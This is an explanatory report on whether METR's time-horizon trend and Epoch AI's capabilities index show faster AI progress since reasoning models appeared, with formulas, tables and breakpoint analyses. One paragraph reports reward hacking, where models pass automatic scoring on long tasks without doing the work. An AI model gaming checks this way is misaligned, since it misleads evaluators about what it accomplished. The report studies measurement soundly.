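# Did measured AI progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

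## What is being measured, and what would count as a speed-up?

AI companies release new language models every few months, and several outside groups test how capable each one is. These groups use the results to estimate a rate of progress, meaning how much the best available model improves in a year. Some have compared the rate before and after 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for success), to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Earlier models mostly began answering at once.

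Most of the evidence comes from two measures. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would take to do it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both groups were trying to avoid the same problem with ordinary tests.

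### Why one benchmark cannot show a long trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored from 0% to 100%. It shows how far apart two models are only if both score somewhere in the middle. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end of the scale. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The much later models o1 and o3 would probably both answer nearly everything correctly on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the floor is about 25%, because guessing alone scores that much.

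Models pass quickly through the middle range of scores, where a benchmark is most useful. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, or run out of room at the top, within one to three years. Measuring a six-year trend therefore requires several benchmarks, and a score of 60% on one has no fixed relation to 60% on the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that no one had built a test easy enough to register GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

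### The time horizon

METR grades each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the procedure.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For some tasks nobody produced a usable time, so METR's researchers estimated one. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR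 measures horizons on a fixed set of tasks, called the task suite, which originally had 170 tasks and which METR (2026) enlarged to 228.

Next, the model attempts each of the same tasks several times, using software that lets it run code and commands. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

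p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues, for example, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), so the model should succeed on about 80% of 15-minute tasks and about 20% of four-hour tasks. Its measured 80% horizon was indeed around 15 minutes. Across models, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the two have grown at nearly the same pace.

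A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, whereas most office work is messier.

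For measuring speed, the trend matters more than any one model's horizon, and it is also less sensitive to errors in METR's human times. If those times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis did not test one possible bias: if METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too.

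The suite can also saturate like any other benchmark. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model can solve and tasks that it cannot, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains, and the strongest models of 2026 fail too few of the tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on the 228-task suite unreliable. Its November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

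### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI does without human times. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of scores. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. In the ECI the models are the students, and whole benchmarks play the part of questions. Epoch AI gives the formula as:

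predicted score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's ability, given by its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ECI at which a model should score 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

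Scores on a single benchmark can seem to speed up or slow down even when ability rises at a constant rate. If the best model gained exactly 10 ECI points a year, going from 130 to 160 in three years, the same formula would predict an ARC-AGI score of about 4% at the start, then 25%, 72% and 96% in the following years. On that benchmark alone, progress would appear to surge in the second year and slow down in the third.

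Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The results overlap, so two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. Ho and colleagues, whose paper describes an earlier version of the method, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses neither release dates nor the computing power behind a model, so if ability rises in a straight line over time, that is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

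The scores do not determine the scale, however. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The public index fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is one-twentieth of the distance between those two models. For this reason, Epoch AI says that the absolute slope of a trend is meaningless and only relative changes in slope are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

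Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A model's score can also differ slightly between tables from different months, because Epoch AI refits the index with new data. The ECI covers a wider range of skills than the time horizon, but its unit has no everyday meaning.

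### From scores to a rate of progress

Getting a rate from either measure requires fitting a line through the models' scores, and the choice of models matters. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so a line through every release would partly reflect the mix of products on sale. Analysts usually fit the line only to record-setting models, those that scored higher at release than every earlier model. This excludes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, after o1, because it scored 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, against o1's 2.28. The restriction gives a clearer picture of the frontier but leaves few data points. It also favours lucky scores, since a model that scored too high by chance may enter the line as a record, while one that scored too low may drop out.

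Analysts draw the line for time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is as tall as the step from 1 hour to 2 hours. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is h₀ × 2^(t/d), and its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + t/d. This is a straight line with slope 1/d, so a straight line on the chart means a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter one.

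A doubling time of d days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year. METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months therefore means growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, and its doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 means a factor of 17. Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 35 at the first rate and about 5,000 at the second. In this literature, "twice as fast" normally means twice as many doublings a year. By that measure, 89 days is about 2.4 times as fast as seven months, even though the yearly growth factor is five times as large.

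All this treats each doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026) disputes that in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, arguing that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Four patterns that data can follow

Whether progress sped up depends on how recent progress compares with progress in an earlier period, called the baseline period. The table shows an invented time horizon, in minutes, under four histories. In the first three, the horizon initially doubles every six months, and any change comes just after the end of year 2.

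| End of year | No change | Level shift | Change of slope | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,024 |

With no change, the horizon quadruples every year. In a level shift, it jumps once, here by a factor of four, and then goes back to quadrupling every year. In a change of slope, the doubling time falls, here from six months to three, so the horizon then grows sixteenfold a year. Under superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The last column shows this with one doubling in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth, without a break in the trend at any particular date.

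A trend break is a date after which the line has a different slope, a different level or both. Only a change of slope is a lasting speed-up starting at that date, but the other histories can look like one. One year after the break, the level-shift and change-of-slope columns are both at 256 minutes, so we need later data to distinguish them. Someone who measured the level-shift column from year 2 to year 4 would count six doublings in 24 months and report a doubling time of four months, although the underlying doubling time was six months throughout.

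One such dispute concerns a real model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that results for public models could support the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but argues that unreleased models rule this out.

Superexponential growth can also be mistaken for a one-time speed-up. The average doubling time in that column is eight months in the first half and about three and a half in the second. Two straight lines would fit it better than one, and the point where they meet would look like a sudden change. Epoch AI describes a test for acceleration that uses a single breakpoint like this, but acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

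### Release dates

If reasoning models caused a break, it should fall near the time they appeared. The following releases matter most for placing it.

| Model | Developer | Release | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | No |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | Yes |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Yes |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Yes |

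Sources differ on which reasoning model came first. Epoch AI starts the reasoning era with o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, while Lee counts o1, released three months later, as the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two release dates because Anthropic released a stronger version under the same name in October 2024. The original version came out in June, three months before o1-preview, so a break dated to the spring or early summer of 2024 would predate any publicly available reasoning model.

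## Have agent time horizons doubled faster since 2024?

METR published a paper with its first long-term trend in time horizons in March 2025, three months after OpenAI released o1. Kwa and colleagues later added o3 to the paper, which then covered 12 frontier models released over six years. The 50% time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Growth was close to exponential, with a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

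METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. Across 10,000 resamples of the tasks and of the models' attempts at them, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days. The interval is fairly narrow because errors tend to raise or lower the models' horizons together, which hardly changes the slope of the trend.

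A single line fitted to six years of data does not show whether the rate changed during them. According to the paper's abstract, the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". The claim is tentative because METR had few models from those years.

### The first estimates

METR began with a much shorter series. It tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 97 software tasks from HCAST, which take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, which take eight hours each. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 added later, the horizon on these tasks doubled about every six months. The error bars were very wide because only two of the models dated from 2023. When METR used only the models from 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months. It concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust.

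The researchers addressed this by extending the series back to earlier models with 66 new tasks, known as SWAA, that take a person between one and 30 seconds. These gave usable scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which could do almost nothing else in the suite. GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 1%. METR's testing software could not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks, so the researchers scored it as zero on those.

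From GPT-4 onwards, models solved at least 97% of the SWAA tasks, so the differences between them come almost entirely from HCAST and RE-Bench. The early and recent parts of the seven-month trend were therefore measured on nearly separate sets of tasks. To check whether the two parts agree, METR estimated the doubling time using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onwards. The result was 172 days, compared with 207 for the full series, and the difference was within the margin of error.

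Other results in the paper hinted at a faster rate from 2024. With the short tasks included, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. o3 was also well above the long-run trend line. If the trend still held, a deviation that large would arise about six times in a thousand (p = 0.006). But the 2024–2025 fit used six frontier models in the original version of the paper and seven in the revised one. Kwa and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the difference in rate was noise, and they left a formal test for a change of slope to future work.

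METR also spent two to three engineer-weeks each on the scaffolds for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but made at most minor changes for the other models. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both came out in 2024, so part of their lead over the 2023 models may reflect this extra work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's summary of the paper, forecasts when models will complete month-long software tasks half the time. Using the faster rate, fitted only to data from 2024 and 2025, brings that date forward by about two and a half years. METR was fairly confident only that the rate was between one and four doublings a year.

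The models of late 2025 did not settle the question. On the original suite, METR's later data put o3's time horizon at 94 minutes and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months later, at 289 minutes, about three times as long. Over those seven months, the horizon would have doubled at 207 days per doubling and nearly quadrupled at 109 days, METR's eventual figure for the period since 2024 on the same suite. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours, so both rates fit. At 80% success, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

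### Time Horizon 1.1

By then the suite was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. In January 2026 METR released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. The removed and revised tasks mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

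METR then refitted the trend using three starting dates. The table shows the doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them, and the yearly growth implied by the newer figures.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on the newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
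| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

On both suites, the doubling time is shorter when the fit starts later. Progress since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as over the full period on the original suite, and 2.2 times as fast on the newer one. The new tasks therefore made the apparent speed-up larger but did not create it. This comparison does not show how much of the speed-up comes from the choice of starting date. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, the shortest of the six doubling times.

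The match in the first row means less than it seems to, because the two six-year lines share their first three points. METR did not run any model from before 2023 on the new suite, because the models were no longer available or would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Instead, it combined the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models. The combined series also follows a straight line slightly less closely than the original did.

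METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Of these, 11 set a record when they came out, compared with 17 on the original suite. The table's rows therefore cover different sets of models as well as different sets of tasks.

The added long tasks made the horizon estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the new one. But METR had timed people on only five of the new suite's 31 longest tasks, and the other 26 have estimated times. In the original suite, it had timed people on six of 14. If the estimated times are too long, the strongest models' horizons will be too long while GPT-4's stays about right, and growth will look faster than it was.

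### Why the newer suite gives a steeper trend

The new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, as these examples show.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
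| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the measured time horizon doubled 4.7 times on the original task suite and 5.9 times on the new one, though the models were the same. About half of the extra growth comes from the new suite's lower figure for GPT-4, and the other half from its higher figure for GPT-5.

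METR changed its testing platform at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the platform's effect, it ran five models on the original tasks with both platforms. The horizon of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 also had lower average scores, and those drops were statistically significant. METR tested three models on the new tasks with both platforms, and each model's horizon was nearly the same on both. METR concluded that the platform explained only a small share of the changes.

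The result for the first version of GPT-4 supports that conclusion. METR tested the model on the new tasks with the old platform, before OpenAI withdrew it, so the switch of platform cannot explain the 35% fall in its time horizon.

That leaves the tasks themselves and some random variation. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them. Recent models do better on some tasks of a given length than on others, so changing the mix of tasks changes the measured growth rate.

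The newer estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies just inside the original interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warns that this is a weak test, because the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, while the new suite kept 155 of the original 170, some in revised form. With so much overlap, the two estimates should be closer than they would be with independent sets of tasks. METR still considers the new suite an improvement. On both suites, the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than over the full period, but the size of the difference depends on which tasks METR included.

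### The horizons of early 2026

In March 2026 METR removed a penalty term that it had mistakenly included when fitting the success curves, as it explains in a study of its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The correction changed the longest time horizons most. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and then lowered it to about 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

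METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 hardly changed between January and October 2026. According to Metavert, it went from 131 days to about 129 (with an interval of 104 to 158). Many press accounts describe this rate as doubling "every four months." Newsroom America attributes it to METR's original plot, but that plot showed a doubling every seven months.

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, and David Rein of METR has called such measurements "extremely noisy." Starting from GPT-5's horizon of about three hours in August 2025, a doubling time of 196 days would give about 6 hours six months later, 129 days would give 8 and 89 days would give 12. The estimate for Opus 4.6 matches the fastest of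 these rates, but its confidence interval includes all three predictions.

Part of the noise comes from having few tasks that the best models fail. Another part comes from the shape of the success curve. In METR's model, the horizon for a success rate p is

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, β comes out at about 1. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, with 289 and 27 minutes, it is about 0.6.

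When a task is twice as long as the 50% horizon, a model with a β of 1 should succeed 33% of the time, and a model with a β of 0.6 should succeed 40% of the time. At the lower β, the curve is flatter, and an error of 10 percentage points in the measured success rate near the horizon is enough to shift the estimated horizon by a doubling. METR measures progress in doublings, so a modest error on a few long tasks can look like several months of progress.

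Models also sometimes satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If a model appears to complete half of its attempts at tasks of a certain length, rescoring 16% of those successes as failures would lower its rate to 42% and, with a β of 0.6, shorten its horizon by about 40%. Older models rarely succeeded on tasks this long, so the scoring of cheating affects recent horizon estimates far more than early ones.

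### Above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The new model was at about that limit. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) describes the chart as having reached 16 hours. It is safest to treat this figure as a lower bound, since the suite cannot reliably measure anything longer. Going from GPT-5's three hours to 16 takes 2.4 doublings, which over nine months would mean a doubling time of under four months. But METR's January interval for GPT-5 extended to eight hours. Going from eight hours to 16 is one doubling in nine months, which is slower than the long-run rate.

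The suite also cannot measure how far above the 16-hour lower bound the model's time horizon might be. A true horizon of 20 hours would mean that progress had slowed since Opus 4.6, while one of 60 hours would mean that it had sped up sharply.

The ceiling matters less at a higher success rate. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar for software people need to rely on, and notes that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview from METR's chart. The suite has tasks well above that length, so METR should be able to measure the 80% trend for longer than the 50% trend. The two trends have been similar overall, but they can diverge for a single model, such as Opus 4.5, which has a large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons.

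By mid-August METR had added no models to its chart after Mythos Preview at either success rate, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR covered OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate report, which has no 80% figure, according to Metavert. METR cautions against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Leaving out a record-setting model can distort the trend as much as measuring one incorrectly.

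The chart supports a weaker claim about 2026 than about earlier years. The horizon kept rising, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fit a doubling time of three or four months better than one of seven. But those estimates are too imprecise to show whether growth sped up further during the year.

Naam's main complaint is that horizons this long do not describe real work. He compares METR-style horizons, extrapolated from ECI scores, with data that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, he puts the real horizon at around 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment of his own, and nine minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam argues that this ratio is growing, which would mean that METR's trend overstates how fast agents are improving at such work. A constant ratio would not affect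 the doubling time.

METR responded to the ceiling with a new set of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially on the extended tasks, while models do worse where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore describes work that a program can check, and we can't assume that other work has the same doubling time. The new results also can't simply be added to the old chart. The January revision changed GPT-4's horizon by as much as 57%, so a continuous series requires models that METR has tested on both the old and new tasks.

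## Have composite capability indices risen faster since 2024?

METR's trend mostly concerns software work, and it rests on a suite that ran short of hard tasks in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a check on METR's result because it covers more kinds of work and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI searched for the date at which the index's trend changed and found that the index rose about twice as fast after that date. Using data from September 2026, it drew separate trend lines for reasoning models and all other models, and the line for reasoning models rose about twice as fast. The two analyses have different baselines, since the first compares against models released before the trend changed and the second against models without reasoning.

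### Searching for a break date

The public index starts in 2023 because older models have few benchmark scores, which leaves a baseline of little more than a year before the spring of 2024. Epoch AI therefore extended the index back to December 2021 for its breakpoint analysis. For models from before 2023, it required only three benchmark scores instead of the usual four, though every record-setting model had at least four. The extended data covered 149 models. Adding the older models barely changed the ranking of the others. The largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's move from 97th to 102nd place.

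Epoch AI then kept only the 17 models that had set a new record score. Four set records between December 2021 and March 2022, but only two did in the next two years, GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The other 11 came after the start of April 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no later model has led the index for much more than three months, and that the median lead since Claude 3 Opus has been about seven weeks.

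Through these 17 points Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date. We can write such a pair of lines as one formula:

ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the break date. Before the break the last term is zero, so the index rises by b points a year. After the break it rises by b + c points a year. If c is zero, the formula describes a single straight line.

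The last term starts from zero, so the two lines always meet at τ. The formula allows a change of slope but not a level shift, so a one-time jump in the data would appear as a steeper slope.

To find τ, Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the date range, which rules out a break very close to either end. For each date, it fitted a, b and c by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the lines and the scores. It then kept the date with the smallest sum. The table gives the result.

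| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI rounds the speed-up to 90% in its headline. It calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, each time resampling the models, picking out the record-setting ones again and refitting both lines.

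The rate after the break is the most precisely estimated of the four quantities. The date of the break is much less certain, even though the search tried more than three candidate break points per day. Its interval spans 17 months, from three days after the release of GPT-4 to 24 days before the release of o1-preview. This timing matters for whether reasoning models caused the change.

Epoch AI also tested its general approach on synthetic data, where the approach could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months. However, detecting a speed-up is easier than dating it, and the real index had only two records in the two years before the break.

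### How well the two lines fit

Two joined lines can always fit at least as closely as one, because a single line is the special case in which c is zero. Epoch AI therefore compared them using AIC and BIC, two scores that fall as the fit gets closer and rise with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Epoch AI counted two parameters for the single line and four for the joined lines, including the break date.

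| Model of the trend | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

A gap in AIC converts to an evidence ratio by the formula e^(gap/2), so the gap of 5.2 gives Epoch AI's ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break. The smaller gap in BIC gives a Bayes factor of 5.7. The AIC values also imply that the break reduces the total squared error by about 40%. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the joined lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The preference for a break is therefore fairly consistent, but it depends on few points.

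The next table shows where the joined lines fit well or poorly. The last column follows from Epoch AI's slopes and scores, which imply an index of about 129.4 on the break date.

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Confidence interval | Fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 | 109.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 | 112.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 | 120.5 |
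| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 | 128.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | 140.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | 154.3 |

After the break, every record is within three points of the line. Three of the six records before it are more than five points from the line. Gopher, an early DeepMind model, is below it, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are above it. The earlier scores are also less certain. GPT-4's interval is 18 points wide, more than two years of progress at the old rate, while o1's is four points wide.

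Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and says that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions. But without them, the only records before the break would be GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are less than a point apart. The older rate of 8.3 points a year therefore depends heavily on the models with the least certain scores.

The choice of fitting method made little difference. Epoch AI originally fitted the second line separately, then moved it up or down to meet the first. After feedback that fitting both lines together would be better, it published a correction using that method. The slopes changed by about 0.1 points a year, and the break moved from 9 April to 8 April 2024.

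A more important limit is that Epoch AI compared the joined lines only with a straight line and left testing a smooth curve for future analysis. Two joined lines would also fit better than a single line if the index had sped up gradually, so the comparison is evidence against a constant rate but can't show that the rate changed abruptly in April 2024.

### The same search on METR's data

Epoch AI also looked for a break in METR's time horizons, using results from the original task suite. The best-fitting break was in October 2024, half a year later than on the ECI, and progress was 40% faster after it. METR's own figures for the same suite suggest a bigger change. Progress since the start of 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as over the full period. METR fitted a separate line to models released since that date, while Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet but could do so at any date.

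Epoch AI roughly equates 5 ECI points with one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling every seven months, and 15.5 points a year to a doubling every four months. These almost exactly match METR's long-run doubling time and its estimate for models since 2023, respectively. Epoch AI derived the conversion by comparing the two measures, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

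### Separate lines for reasoning models

An Epoch AI study of four capability measures, published in April 2026, again found a speed-up in the ECI. In September, Epoch AI analyzed the index again with a simpler method. It split the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups, identified the record-setting models in each, and fitted a straight line to each group's records instead of searching for a break date.

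The sorting rule is approximate. Epoch AI counted every model released up to and including GPT-4.5, on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions:

- o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI
- DeepSeek-R1
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet

It counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, although some developers still released models that answered directly. This doesn't distort the reasoning line, because those models scored too low to set records in that group. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 137.5 in April 2025, two days before o3 scored 147.1. But the rule cuts the non-reasoning line short. The original Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025 without a thinking mode, scored 140.6. That would have been a non-reasoning record, almost three points above where the line would have been by then.

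The non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4, which Epoch AI considers the first frontier model in the standard index. Unlike the breakpoint analysis, this one uses no models from before 2023.

| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 10 | 13 |
| First record | GPT-4, March 2023 | o1-mini, September 2024 |
| Last record | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
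| Points a year | 6 | 14 |

The unrounded rates are about 6.4 for non-reasoning models and 14.2 for reasoning models, so the frontier for reasoning models has advanced 2.2 times as fast. This compares two kinds of model rather than two periods, and the lines overlap for more than five months. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as a record on the non-reasoning line with a score of 134.3, although o1-mini had already reached 136.6.

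The two lines do not have to meet, so this design can show a level shift as well as a change of slope, and both appear. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line begins at 137.3, while the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6. This gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. By the end of February 2025, the gap had grown to 8.3 points.

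The record for non-reasoning models rose by an average of 6 points a year, but almost all of the gain came after Claude 3 Opus. The record rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and then by 11.1 points in the next year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The second rate is not far below that of reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had therefore also begun to improve faster in 2024, which fits the spring date from the breakpoint analysis.

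GPT-4's long lead therefore strongly affects the comparison. Its score of 126.2 is about three points above the fitted line, and Claude 3 Opus is almost three points below it. If OpenAI had released a weaker GPT-4, the first year would look less flat and the non-reasoning line would be steeper, so the contrast between the groups would be smaller.

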